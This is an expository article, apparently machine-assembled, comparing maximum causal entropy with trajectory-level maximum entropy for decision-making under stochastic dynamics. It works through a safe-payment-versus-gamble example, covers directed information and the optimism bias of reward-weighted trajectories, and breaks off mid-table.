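# Maximum causal entropy and trajectory-level maximum entropy when outcomes are partly random

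## Choices, chance and entropy

Maximum-entropy methods model how a person, an animal or a machine makes a series of decisions. They describe a decision-maker that seeks reward while staying as random as possible. Engineers use them to compute behaviour for robots and software from a stated goal, and to infer someone's goal from their behaviour. Economists independently reached nearly the same equations in a field called dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the two literatures together.

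Entropy is the usual measure of randomness, and a sequence of decisions has more than one entropy to maximise. In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues maximised the entropy of the whole course of events. In 2010, they instead maximised causal entropy, which measures only the randomness of the choices. The two versions give the same answer when the decision-maker's surroundings are predictable, but they differ when chance plays a part. The 2008 version can then describe a decision-maker who acts as if chance outcomes will be favourable.

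### The decision problem

The standard setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of states s (the situations the decision-maker, or agent, can be in), actions a, a reward r(s,a) for taking an action in a state, and dynamics P(s'|s,a), the probabilities of the next state s' given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The dynamics are deterministic if every action in every state has only one possible next state, and stochastic otherwise. For example, the dynamics of a car braking on ice are stochastic because the car may or may not stop.

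A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy from a starting state produces a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions in one episode. The trajectory's return is its total reward, and the policy's expected return is the average return over the trajectories it might produce. Many treatments also discount later rewards by a factor γ per step. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, points out that discounting is equivalent to changing the dynamics so that each step has probability 1 − γ of ending the episode in a state with no reward. The formulas below therefore omit discounting.

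The probability of a trajectory is a product with two kinds of factor. For a trajectory τ that starts in s₀, Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it in a form equivalent to this:

p(τ) = p(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · P(s₁|s₀,a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · P(s₂|s₁,a₁) · …

The π terms are policy factors, which the agent chooses. The P terms are transition factors, which the environment supplies and the agent can influence only indirectly, by acting to reach one state rather than another. The two maximum-entropy methods differ almost entirely in whether they leave the transition factors unchanged.

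An agent that maximises only expected return has no reason to randomise. Barring exact ties, one action in each state is best, and the optimal policy always takes it. As Rawat and Rust note, different people in the same observed situation typically make different choices, which a model with only one possible action per state cannot account for. Such a model would assign probability zero to any slip by a demonstrator. Adding a reward for randomness gives every action some probability and better actions more of it. Gleave and Toyer describe the effect as treating a demonstrator's poor actions as random mistakes.

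### Measuring randomness

The measure comes from communication engineering. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, asked how much "choice" or uncertainty a set of probabilities contains and defined its entropy as

H(p) = −Σ p_i log p_i.

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and highest, at log n, when all n outcomes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, a fair coin has entropy 0.693, and a bet that wins one time in ten has entropy 0.325.

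Shannon derived the formula from three requirements. The measure should vary continuously with the probabilities; among equally likely outcomes, it should grow with their number; and if one choice is broken down into two successive choices, the total should be the weighted sum of the parts. Only the formula above, up to a constant multiple, meets all three. Shannon gave this proof little weight and thought the real justification for the definition lay in what one could do with it. The third requirement implies that the entropy of two events together equals the entropy of the first plus the average entropy that remains in the second once the first is known. So the entropy of a whole trajectory is a sum over its steps, to which each action and each chance event contributes.

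A related quantity compares two sets of probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of p from q is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i),

the average under p of the logarithm of the ratio between them. It is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise, and it becomes infinite if p gives some probability to an outcome that q rules out. The order matters. A one-in-ten bet has a divergence of 0.368 from a fair coin, while a fair coin has a divergence of 0.511 from the one-in-ten bet. The first of these figures is also 0.693 − 0.325, the gap between the coin's entropy and the bet's, and this holds generally: maximising entropy over n outcomes is the same as minimising the divergence from equal probabilities.

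### Why reward enters as an exponential

Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, turned entropy into a rule of inference. When many distributions fit the few known facts, such as an average, the principle of maximum entropy is to choose the one with the highest entropy, because it is "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". Any other choice would assume something the facts do not support.

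Paul Penfield's MIT course notes, *Principle of Maximum Entropy*, illustrate the rule with a restaurant that sells a burger meal for $1, a chicken meal for $2 and a fish meal for $3. The average customer pays $1.75. Many mixes of orders would give that average, and the one with maximum entropy is 0.466 burger, 0.318 chicken and 0.216 fish. Each extra dollar multiplies the probability by the same factor, about 0.68. This constant ratio makes the distribution exponential, and the same form appears whenever the known fact is an average.

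Replace price with reward and the reason is easy to see. Suppose the aim is to maximise expected reward plus α times entropy, where α is some positive number. Move a sliver of probability from outcome i to outcome j. Per unit of probability moved, expected reward changes by r_j − r_i, and the entropy term changes by α log(p_i/p_j). At the best distribution no such move can help, so the two changes must cancel:

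log(p_j/p_i) = (r_j − r_i)/α, which means that p_i is proportional to exp(r_i/α).

The differences in reward determine the ratios of the probabilities. This rule is called the softmax. Maximizing entropy with the expected reward fixed, instead of adding an entropy bonus, gives the same family of distributions. The constraint then determines α, much as the average of $1.75 determined the factor of 0.68.

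Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves the result for α = 1 and gives the maximum of expected reward plus entropy as log Σ exp(r_i), the "log-sum-exp" of the rewards. If two actions give rewards of 1 and 0 with certainty, the softmax assigns probability 0.731 to the better one. Its expected reward is 0.731 and its entropy is 0.582, which add up to log(e + 1) = 1.313. The log-sum-exp behaves like a smoothed maximum. It exceeds the largest single reward, here by 0.313, but never by more than the logarithm of the number of actions.

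The maximum-entropy principle has a defence that does not rest on intuitions about ignorance. Gleave and Toyer mention that if an adversary may pick the true distribution from all those that fit the data, the maximum-entropy distribution minimises the expected log loss. The step from data to constraint is harder to justify. In practice, people observe an average in a finite sample and require the model's expected value to equal it. Uffink (1996) found Jaynes's argument for that step unsatisfactory and showed that other ways of turning data into constraints lead to very different probabilities. The objection has some force for decisions under chance, because the average over a few episodes reflects the luck in those episodes.

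### Temperature

The temperature α is the weight on entropy relative to reward. With the two sure payments of 1 and 0, the better action has probability 0.525 at temperature 10, 0.731 at temperature 1 and 0.99995 at temperature 0.1. Lowering the temperature has the same effect in problems with many steps. Rawat and Rust explain that an infinite temperature gives a policy that picks uniformly among the actions, and a temperature of zero gives ordinary reward maximisation.

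Reward and temperature affect the policy only through their ratio. Halving the temperature α has the same effect as doubling every reward, so, as Levine observes, an explicit temperature adds no generality, though it makes the limit at zero easier to discuss. In practice, a reward of 5 has no meaning for these methods without a stated temperature.

Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own policies, which raises the question of what the entropy bonus represents. Economists instead assume that the agent always takes the best action, but that its preferences shift slightly in ways an observer cannot see, so its choices only look random. Kang proves that if these shifts follow a Gumbel distribution with unit scale and mean zero, the economists' model and the entropy model at temperature 1 have the same policy and the same distribution of trajectories. No amount of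 data on states and actions could then distinguish the two models. The proof applies to causal entropy, where the bonus is on each choice, and does not support maximising the entropy of whole trajectories when the dynamics are stochastic.

### From reward to policy, and from behaviour to reward

Maximum-entropy methods are used for two tasks. In the forward task, the reward is known and the problem is to find a policy. If the dynamics are also known, one can work backwards from the end of the episode, computing each state's value from the values of the states that may follow it. If the dynamics are unknown, the agent has to learn from sampled experience, as in reinforcement learning. Soft reinforcement learning is the variant that maximizes expected reward plus temperature times causal entropy.

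Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of finding a reward function that explains recorded behaviour, such as the choices of a driver, a shopper or a doctor. Rawat and Rust cite what they believe to be its largest published application, a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters that a Google team fitted to 110 million trips. Recommendations based on the model improved a global measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. The advantage of recovering a reward function over copying the behaviour is that it can guide action in situations the recordings never covered. However, many reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well.

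The inverse task includes the forward one, because an algorithm has to predict how someone with a candidate reward would act in order to judge whether that reward explains the data. Any mistake in that prediction carries over into the inferred reward. For example, a model that assumes people expect to be lucky will infer the wrong rewards for people who don't.

### A safe payment and a gamble

The smallest problem in which the two methods differ has a single choice. The agent can take a safe action, which gives a reward of 1, or a gamble, which gives 5 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The temperature is 1. The gamble's expected reward is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so an agent that maximized only expected return would always take the safe action.

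Let g be the probability that the policy takes the gamble. There are three possible trajectories:

| Trajectory | Policy factor | Transition factor | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 − g | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble and win | g | 0.1 | 5 |
| Gamble and lose | g | 0.9 | 0 |

The expected return is 1 − 0.5g. The agent controls only g, so whatever value it picks, losses will outnumber wins nine to one among the gambles.

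Suppose a modeller ignores where the factors came from, treats the three rows as options the agent can choose, and gives each more probability the higher its reward. "Gamble and win" has the highest reward, so it gains the most. But the agent can only choose to gamble, and it then wins one time in ten. A model built on whole trajectories can therefore treat winning as something the agent chose, which makes the gamble look better than it is. Later sections call this distortion optimism. According to Levine, the method implicitly assumes that the agent can adjust the dynamics as well as its actions, with a penalty for departing from the true probabilities. Under this penalty, an impossible outcome stays impossible, but an unlikely and very good one can still dominate the decision.

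A distribution over three trajectories has two free parameters, and the agent controls only one. It therefore cannot produce most such distributions, including any in which wins are more than a ninth as common as losses.

This difference disappears when the dynamics are deterministic. If the gamble always paid 5, or always paid nothing, there would be two actions and two trajectories, and choosing an action would be the same as choosing a trajectory. Gleave and Toyer show that the two methods are equivalent in every deterministic problem.

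## Which entropy to maximise

When outcomes are partly random, both the agent's actions and what happens to it are uncertain, so anyone who rewards an agent for entropy has to decide which uncertainty to count. The joint entropy, H(S,A), includes both, because it measures the uncertainty of the whole trajectory. The conditional entropy, H(A|S), measures how uncertain the actions are given the full sequence of states, including later ones. The causal entropy, H(A||S), measures how uncertain each action is given only the current state and everything before it.

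### A difference of one index

Number the steps from 1 to T, and write S_1:t for the first t states. Someone with the complete list of states would give the actions the probability

P(A|S) = ∏ P(A_t | S_1:T, A_1:t−1),

where the product runs over all T steps. Someone following the episode live would give them the probability

P(A||S) = ∏ P(A_t | S_1:t, A_1:t−1).

The formulas differ only in the last index on the states, which is T in the first and t in the second. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) build their method on this difference in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. The double bar in P(A||S) is read as "causally conditioned on". If the agent's policy depends only on the current state, each factor of the second product is π(a_t|s_t), so P(A||S) is the product of all the policy factors of a trajectory, without the transition factors.

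The entropies are the averages of the negative logarithms of these products, and both are sums over steps:

H(A|S) = Σ H(A_t | S_1:T, A_1:t−1)

H(A||S) = Σ H(A_t | S_1:t, A_1:t−1)

Here H(X|Y) is the average entropy that remains in X once Y is known.

In the gamble example, the first state is the starting point and the second is one of three outcomes: a payment of 1, a win of 5, or nothing. The policy that maximises reward plus causal entropy is the softmax of the expected rewards, 1 and 0.5, and it gambles 37.75% of the time. Its causal entropy is 0.663 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which is the uncertainty about the action for someone watching live, before the outcome is known. The conditional entropy is zero, because anyone who knows the outcome knows which action led to it. The joint entropy is 0.786 nats, calculated over three trajectories with probabilities 0.622, 0.038 and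 0.340.

"Live" refers to what the decision-maker could see. Ziebart and colleagues also model a mechanic who has to test a car's components to find out which have failed. The mechanic's choices cannot depend on faults that no test has yet revealed, so the model conditions each action on the observations made so far instead of on the true state of the car. The same restriction still defines the method. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026) apply the method to very large populations in which each member responds to the crowd's behaviour, and explain that "causal" rules out any use of future information about the trajectory.

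### Why hindsight lowers the entropy

H(A|S) never exceeds H(A||S). The proof compares the two sums term by term. At step t, both condition on the earlier actions and the states up to t, but H(A|S) also conditions on the states from t+1 to T. Extra information cannot increase uncertainty on average, so each term of H(A|S) is at most as large as the matching term of H(A||S). The two terms are equal when the later states give no further information about the action.

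Hindsight can also be partial. If an observer of the gamble learned only whether the agent won 5, a win would show that the agent had gambled, while the absence of a win would lower the probability that it had from 0.378 to 0.353. The average remaining entropy would be 0.625, a little below the causal entropy of 0.663.

Conditional entropy suits problems in which all the background information exists before the predictions start. Conditional random fields, a family of models that maximise it, are a standard tool for labelling text, where the whole sentence is available from the start and the labels do not affect the words. An agent's actions do affect later states, so rewarding conditional entropy would reward the agent for randomising only where those states do not reveal its choice. In the gamble example they always reveal it, so the conditional entropy is zero whatever the agent does.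 The agent then always takes the safe action, as if the objective had no entropy term.

### Channels with feedback

Causal conditioning comes from communication theory, where engineers faced a form of the same problem. The field's usual measure of dependence between two sequences is mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), the reduction in uncertainty about Y from knowing X. Mutual information is symmetric, so it cannot show whether the sender influences the receiver or the reverse.

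Permuter, Weissman and Goldsmith, in *Finite State Channels with Time-Invariant Deterministic Feedback*, give an example where this causes a problem. A channel outputs a fair coin flip each time, whatever its input, so it cannot carry a message and its capacity is zero. But the sender sees each output and uses it as the next input. After N rounds, the mutual information between inputs and outputs is N − 1 bits, almost one bit per use. All of this dependence comes from the effect of outputs on later inputs.

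Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, trace the remedy to Hans Marko, who in the 1960s began to develop a theory of communication in which both parties send and receive. He applied it to the interaction of two monkeys, measuring how much each one's actions influenced the other's. In 1990 James Massey defined directed information, which replaces the single bar with a double one:

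I(X→Y) = H(Y) − H(Y||X).

This is zero for the useless channel, as it should be. Ziebart and colleagues took their notation from Gerhard Kramer's 1998 doctoral thesis, which developed causal conditioning.

Massey also proved a conservation law: the mutual information between two sequences equals the directed information one way plus the directed information from the past of the second sequence back to the first. Applied to states and actions, the law gives the exact gap between the two entropies:

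H(A||S) − H(A|S) = directed information from past actions to states.

Conditional entropy is the randomness of the agent's choices minus the effect those choices have on the world. In the gamble example, that effect equals the full 0.663 nats of randomness, so the conditional entropy is zero.

The theory also provides a clean way to separate the agent from its environment. Permuter and colleagues prove that any joint distribution factorises as

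P(S,A) = P(A||S) · P(S||A),

where the second factor conditions each state only on earlier states and actions. This is the split into policy factors and transition factors again, so an agent can change the first part and leave the second exactly as it was. The more familiar factorisation, P(S) · P(A|S), does not have this property. If the agent gambles more often, wins and losses become more common, so P(S) changes along with the policy.

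### What joint entropy rewards

The joint entropy is the average negative logarithm of P(S,A). Substituting the causal factorisation turns the product into a sum. For Markov dynamics and a known starting state, the result is

H(S,A) = H(A||S) + Σ H(S_t | S_t−1, A_t−1).

The last sum is the transition entropy, the uncertainty of each next state given the current state and action. Gleave and Toyer derive the same split by applying the chain rule for entropy one step at a time. At each step, they add the uncertainty of the next state given the history, then the uncertainty of the action given that state and the history. In the gamble example, the lottery has an entropy of 0.325 and the agent enters it 37.75% of the time, so the transition entropy is 0.123. Adding the causal entropy of 0.663 gives 0.786.

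The agent does not choose how random each transition is, but it does choose how often to face a random one. An agent rewarded for joint entropy can raise its score by seeking out noise. Hold the true dynamics fixed, so that a gamble still wins one time in ten, and maximise expected reward plus joint entropy at temperature 1. As a function of the probability g of gambling, the objective is

1 − 0.5g + h(g) + 0.325g,

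where h(g) is the entropy of the choice itself. At the maximum, log((1 − g)/g) = 0.5 − 0.325 = 0.175, which gives g = 0.456. Without the last term, the right-hand side would be 0.5 and g would be 0.378. The agent treats the lottery as if it paid 0.325 more than it does, simply for being unpredictable.

| Entropy added to the reward | Its value when g = 0.3775 | Best probability of gambling | Expected return |
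|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Causal | 0.663 | 0.378 | 0.811 |
| Joint | 0.786 | 0.456 | 0.772 |

Causal entropy lowers the return because it makes the policy random. Joint entropy lowers it further because it also makes the agent favour the lottery. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the extra term in joint entropy "bonus entropy" and says that causal entropy removes it, so the policy no longer heads for the noisiest parts of the environment. Gleave and Toyer likewise recommend causal entropy whenever the dynamics are stochastic.

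The bonus of 0.325 depends only on the odds, so it would be just as large if the rare outcome were a loss of 5 instead of a win. This bonus for randomness is therefore different from optimism. The reward-weighted trajectory distribution differs because it also makes good outcomes more likely.

Lowering the temperature only partly reduces the preference for noise under joint entropy. At temperature α, the log-odds between two actions under joint entropy are the difference in expected reward divided by α, plus the difference in transition entropy, which α does not affect. At temperature 0.1, the gamble has a probability of only 0.009 under joint entropy and 0.007 under causal entropy. But when two actions have equal expected rewards, lowering the temperature does not reduce the preference for the noisier one. For example, if one of two equally rewarding doors leads to a single room and the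 other to one of two identical rooms at random, the agent picks the second door two times in three at every temperature.

Another problem is that transition entropy depends on how finely the modeller describes the states. Suppose the gamble is a draw from an urn of ten balls, one of which wins, and the state records which ball was drawn. The odds and the prize are the same as before, but the transition entropy rises from 0.325 to log 10 = 2.303, and the best probability of gambling under joint entropy rises from 0.456 to 0.858. Under causal entropy, that probability stays at 0.378.

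Causal entropy has a similar weakness in how it treats actions. If the modeller replaces the safe action with two identical safe buttons, the probability of gambling falls from 0.378 to 0.233. The dynamics still matter because they determine which choices the agent will face later, and causal entropy rewards having more of them. With the original single safe button, if losing the gamble led to a second choice between two equally worthless buttons, the probability of gambling would rise from 0.378 to 0.531. Causal entropy removes the reward for chance, but the modeller still has to consider what counts as a separate action and whether extra options deserve a reward.

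### Rewarding noise on purpose

The extra term may be welcome to researchers who want an agent to reach as many different situations as possible. The maximum occupancy principle rewards the entropy of each action plus the entropy of the next state given that action, the same two terms as in the joint entropy. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, worked out what agents with this and similar aims would learn about their surroundings. In their five-state example for this principle, one opening action reveals an unknown fact about the dynamics, while the alternatives produce observations unrelated to it. When both terms have equal weight and the policy depends only on the current state, the optimal policies take the informative action only one time in three.

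Another of their examples is a machine with an alarm that may or may not ring one day. The agent can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off a display, or it can leave the display running. The display shows random digits and colours according to a rule the agent already knows. A reward for surprising observations always favours the display, however heavily the agent discounts the future. The agents in these examples had no other goal, so the examples do not measure how much the entropy term would distort a task with a substantial reward of its own. But they weaken the usual argument that rewarding randomness in the environment makes an agent explore.

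"State entropy" can also mean how evenly an agent spreads its time over the states in the long run. Grytskyy, Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote (2023) use it this way in *A general Markov decision process formalism for action-state entropy-regularized reward maximization*, which puts separate weights on action entropy and state entropy. An agent that walks round a loop of ten rooms, always in the same order, has the highest possible state entropy, log 10, but a transition entropy of zero. Grytskyy and colleagues prove that any mixture with non-negative weights gives a concave problem, which has no misleading local optima, if one optimises the long-run frequencies of states and actions instead of the policy directly. Since all these mixtures can be optimised this way, the choice between them depends on what the entropy is for. A state term makes sense for spreading the agent's visits evenly, but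 entropy meant to model the randomness in someone's choices should exclude randomness from the environment.

### The worst case for a forecaster

The worst-case argument for maximum entropy has a counterpart for causal entropy. Suppose a forecaster watches someone act and, before each action, assigns a probability to every option. The forecaster's loss after each action is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the action taken. This log loss is zero if that probability was 1 and infinite if it was 0. The forecaster knows the dynamics and a few averages of the person's behaviour, such as the expected reward, but not the policy. Requiring a model to reproduce such averages is called feature matching.

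Many policies fit the known averages, and the forecaster wants to limit the damage if the true one is the worst of them. Ziebart and colleagues prove that the best forecast for this purpose is the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that fit:

min over forecasts q of max over policies π of −E_π[log q(A||S)] = max over policies π of H_π(A||S),

where π ranges over the policies that fit the averages. (Their own statement of the theorem omits the minus sign.) Chen and Ziebart, in *Discriminative System Identification via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, give a short proof for a mirror-image problem, in which the policy is known and the dynamics are not. The argument carries over directly:

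1. If the forecaster knew the true policy, the best forecast would be that policy, and the expected loss would equal its causal entropy.
2. An adversary who had to reveal the true policy before the forecaster spoke would therefore pick the one with the highest causal entropy.
3. Under mild conditions, Lagrangian duality guarantees that the order of moves does not matter. A forecaster who has to speak first can keep the worst-case loss down to the same amount.

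In his 2010 doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart credits the underlying idea to Grünwald and Dawid, who had proved results of this kind for ordinary entropy. He adds the restriction to information that has already arrived.

A version of the theorem also holds for games with several players. In *Maximum Causal Entropy Correlated Equilibria for Markov Games*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey describe the same guarantee in terms of betting, saying that the forecast maximises the worst-case growth rate of a gambler's money. A gambler who divides a stake among the possible actions in proportion to their forecast probabilities keeps only the part placed on the action that occurs. At fixed odds, the logarithm of the gambler's wealth therefore falls with each unit of log loss.

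### Why the guarantee fails for the other entropies

The gamble example can't illustrate the theorem with only two actions, because the expected reward already determines how often the person gambles. Suppose there is a third action, passing, which pays 0, and the forecaster knows that the person's expected reward is 0.5. The person might then gamble every time, never gamble and split evenly between the safe payment and passing, or do anything in between.

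The policy with the highest causal entropy takes each action a third of the time. A forecaster who announces these probabilities has a loss of log 3 = 1.099 per episode whatever the person does. Any other forecast has a higher expected loss if the person chooses each action a third of the time, so no forecast has a better worst case.

The policy that maximises joint entropy under the same constraint, with the true dynamics held fixed, gives the gamble a probability of 0.409 and the other two actions 0.295 each. A forecaster who uses this policy has a loss of 1.219 if the person never gambles, above 1.099.

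These probabilities would be right for a forecaster who also had to predict the lottery's outcome. That forecaster would lose another 0.325, on average, each time the person gambled, and would make up for this by giving gambling more probability, until the total expected loss was 1.219 whether the person gambled or not. Maximising joint entropy protects someone who has to predict the whole trajectory, including chance events. Someone who only has to predict the person's actions gives up accuracy for protection they don't need.

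Conditional entropy is the right measure for a reader who sees the whole list of outcomes before guessing the actions. In this example, such a reader never makes a mistake, so every policy has a conditional entropy of zero and maximising it does not favour any of them. If a live forecaster broke the tie by predicting that the person always gambles, the forecaster's loss would be infinite as soon as the person took the safe payment. Ziebart and colleagues note that averaging over the unknown future states, a common way to turn a hindsight model into a live one, does not restore the guarantee.

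### What the theorem requires

The forecaster has to know the dynamics, because forecasting the early steps well depends on knowing which states and choices are likely to follow. The guarantee is also an expectation over those later steps under the true probabilities. A forecaster who believed the gamble won half the time would work with the wrong set of possible policies.

The averages also have to be achievable. No policy in the original two-action example has an expected return above 1, but the average reward in a small sample can exceed 1. If a person takes the safe payment six times and gambles four times, a single win raises the average to 1.1. The chance of at least one win in four gambles is 34%. Ziebart and colleagues point out that the modeller can avoid this problem by calculating the demonstrator's averages from the known dynamics instead of the observed outcomes. Six safe actions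 and four gambles then give an expected reward of 0.8, which a policy can match exactly.

Their proof also assumes that the modelled distribution gives every action a nonzero probability. They say that simple changes, such as letting the averages match only to within a small margin, extend the result to the remaining cases.

Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee's usefulness depends on which averages the forecaster knows. Chen and Ziebart warn that too few constraints lead to poor predictions and that too many lead to overfitting when data are limited. A forecaster with good reason to think that people rarely gamble could do better than the theorem's cautious forecast most of the time. The theorem supports using causal entropy to predict someone else's behaviour, but it does not imply that engineers should design robots to act at random.

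Ziebart and colleagues tested the predictions in a simulated chase. Three agents moved around a four-by-four grid, each with its own preferences about sharing a square with each of the others. An attempted move succeeded with a probability between 0.2 and 1, depending on the agent. For each of six settings, the models learned from five sequences of 40 steps and predicted the actions in a sixth sequence. The causal-entropy model consistently had a lower average loss per action than a hindsight model averaged over future states. Averaging the hindsight model this way amounts to weighting whole trajectories by reward, so the result does not show how a joint-entropy model with the true dynamics held fixed would have performed.

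## Computing a policy by weighting whole trajectories

The trajectory-level method considers every way an episode could go and gives more probability to the ways that pay more. Each trajectory gets a weight, equal to its probability under the dynamics multiplied by the exponential of its total reward:

weight(τ) = p(s₀) · P(s₁|s₀,a₀) · P(s₂|s₁,a₁) · … · exp(total reward of τ).

Dividing the weights by their sum gives the reward-weighted trajectory distribution. At a temperature α other than 1, the exponent is the total reward divided by α. The formula has no policy factors because the method has to find the policy. The policy's probability for an action in a state at a given step is that action's share of the total weight of all trajectories that pass through the state at that step.

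### Conditioning on success

Levine derives the formula by treating control as Bayesian inference. He adds an imaginary yes-or-no variable O_t to every time step, called an optimality variable, and sets the probability of a "yes" to

p(O_t = 1 | s_t, a_t) = exp(r(s_t,a_t)).

Suppose the agent chooses actions uniformly at random, and we condition on every O_t being 1. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of each trajectory is proportional to its original probability times the probability that every O_t is 1 along that trajectory. The product of the exponentials is the exponential of the total reward, so the result is the reward-weighted distribution. If all states have the same number of actions and all episodes have the same length, the random choice of actions contributes the same factor to every trajectory, and that factor cancels.

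A positive reward would make exp(r) greater than 1, so it could not be a probability. Levine subtracts the largest possible reward from every reward, which leaves the conditional distribution unchanged. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026), a study of exploration, keeps the positive rewards and notes that they do not harm the inference.

In the gamble example, after subtracting 5 from each reward, the safe action succeeds with probability exp(−4) = 0.0183. A winning gamble succeeds with certainty and a losing one with probability exp(−5) = 0.0067, so gambling succeeds with probability 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.0067 = 0.1061. If the agent was equally likely to take either action beforehand, the probability that it gambled given success is 0.1061 / (0.1061 + 0.0183) = 0.853.

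That correctly answers what the agent probably did, given that things went well, but the method uses the answer to decide what the agent should do next. For example, every lottery winner bought a ticket, but that isn't a reason to buy one. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) describes this "optimistic inference" as a known problem, in which conditioning on reaching a goal favours trajectories where chance happened to bring the goal about. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls the optimism an artefact of exact inference, which means more computing power won't remove it.

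### Trading reward against the dynamics

The same distribution solves an optimisation problem that needs no imaginary variables. Let P(τ) be the probability of a trajectory when the agent acts uniformly at random and the true dynamics apply. Now choose any distribution q over trajectories to maximise

E_q[total reward] − α KL(q‖P).

By the same argument that produced the softmax, the best q(τ) is proportional to P(τ) exp(total reward/α).

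The problem is that q can be any distribution over trajectories, so it can change the chance events as well as the actions. The KL divergence splits into one part for actions that depart from uniform randomness and another for chance events that depart from the true dynamics. Up to a constant, the part for actions is the usual entropy bonus. The part for chance events penalizes q for assuming better luck but does not rule it out. Under deterministic dynamics, as *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) shows, this penalty is infinite, so q can only change the actions. Maximum causal entropy imposes the same limit under stochastic dynamics by requiring q to keep the true transition probabilities.

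Writing the divergence out also shows how this objective differs from a bonus for joint entropy:

−KL(q‖P) = H(q) + E_q[log P(τ)].

The first term on the right is the joint entropy, which rewards noise. If q kept the true dynamics, the second term would cancel that reward exactly, so all of the distortion in trajectory weighting comes from the freedom to change the dynamics. The urn with ten balls, which made the gamble more appealing under joint entropy, therefore makes no difference here, because nine losing balls with probability 0.1 each have the same total weight as one losing outcome with probability 0.9.

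### Working backwards

Listing every trajectory is rarely practical. Ten steps with four actions and three possible outcomes for each action already give 62 billion of them. The alternative is to work backwards from the last step T with what Levine calls backward messages. The message β_t(s,a) is the probability that every step from t onwards succeeds, given that the agent takes action a in state s. The calculation runs as follows:

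1. At the last step, set β_T(s,a) = exp(r(s,a)).
2. For each state, add up the messages of its actions: β_t(s) = Σ_a β_t(s,a). (This leaves out the constant factor from the uniform choice of actions.)
3. Move back one step: β_t(s,a) = exp(r(s,a)) · Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) β_t+1(s').
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the first step. The policy is π(a|s) = β_t(s,a) / β_t(s).

Logarithms turn the messages into values. With Q(s,a) = log β_t(s,a) and V(s) = log β_t(s), steps 2 and 3 become

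V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a)

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + log E[exp V(s')],

where the expectation is over the next state under the true dynamics. The second line is the log-mean-exp backup. The policy is exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), a softmax of the action values. Rawat gives the version with a temperature, in which the last term is α log E[exp(V(s')/α)].

The formula for V is a smoothed maximum over actions, which makes sense because the agent chooses its actions. The formula for Q applies nearly the same operation to the next states, which the agent does not choose. It takes the log-mean-exp of V(s'), whereas an ordinary backup would take the average. The log-mean-exp is never below the average, and equals it only when all the possible next states have the same value. The method therefore never undervalues a risky action, and, as Levine points out, a single very good outcome can dominate the result even if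 the likely outcomes are terrible.

The overvaluation grows over a series of chance events. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 20 for winning four draws in a row, each with a one-in-ten chance, and the first loss ends the episode with nothing. The log-mean-exp backup gives a value of 17.7 before the last draw and, working backward, 15.4, 13.1 and, before the first draw, 10.8. Each draw divides the chance of success by ten but lowers the value by only log 10 ≈ 2.3. The chance of winning all four draws is one in 10,000, so the expected reward is 0.002, yet the policy would choose the draws over a certain reward of 10 more often than not.

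### The price of luck

The weighted distribution also implies its own transition probabilities. Conditioning the next state on later success gives

P̂(s'|s,a) = P(s'|s,a) exp V(s') / E[exp V(s')].

These are the tilted dynamics, which shift probability towards next states with high values. According to *Approximation of risk-averse optimal feedback control* (2025), specialists in rare events call this kind of reweighting exponential tilting or twisting. The paper's method tilts towards costly outcomes, which makes a controller cautious, whereas trajectory weighting tilts towards rewarding ones.

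The policy and the tilted dynamics belong together. Multiplying them for a single step gives

π(a|s) · P̂(s'|s,a) = P(s'|s,a) · exp(r(s,a)) · exp(V(s') − V(s)).

Over a whole episode, the values cancel from one step to the next, apart from V(s₀), leaving the reward-weighted distribution. An agent that follows this policy would therefore produce that distribution if the environment obeyed P̂, but the environment obeys P. Gleave and Toyer note that if a trajectory includes a transition with probability ε, no policy can make the trajectory more likely than ε. The weighted distribution can far exceed this bound if the trajectory's return is high enough.

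The penalty that Levine describes for changing the dynamics has an exact form:

log E_P[exp V(s')] = max over distributions P̃ of { E_P̃[V(s')] − KL(P̃‖P) }.

The maximum is at the tilted dynamics, so the backup values an action as if the agent could choose the probabilities of the next state, subject to a penalty equal to the KL divergence from the true probabilities. For a single outcome with probability p, the penalty is −log p, which Gleave and Toyer call a "log cost". It is 2.303 for a one-in-ten win and 13.8 for a one-in-a-million win. Because the penalty grows so slowly as outcomes become rarer, a large enough reward easily outweighs it.

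### The gamble, worked through

In the gamble example, each payment acts as the value of the state in which the episode ends. The three trajectories have these weights at temperature 1:

| Trajectory | Transition factor | exp(reward) | Weight | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 2.718 | 2.718 | 0.147 |
| Gamble and win | 0.1 | 148.413 | 14.841 | 0.804 |
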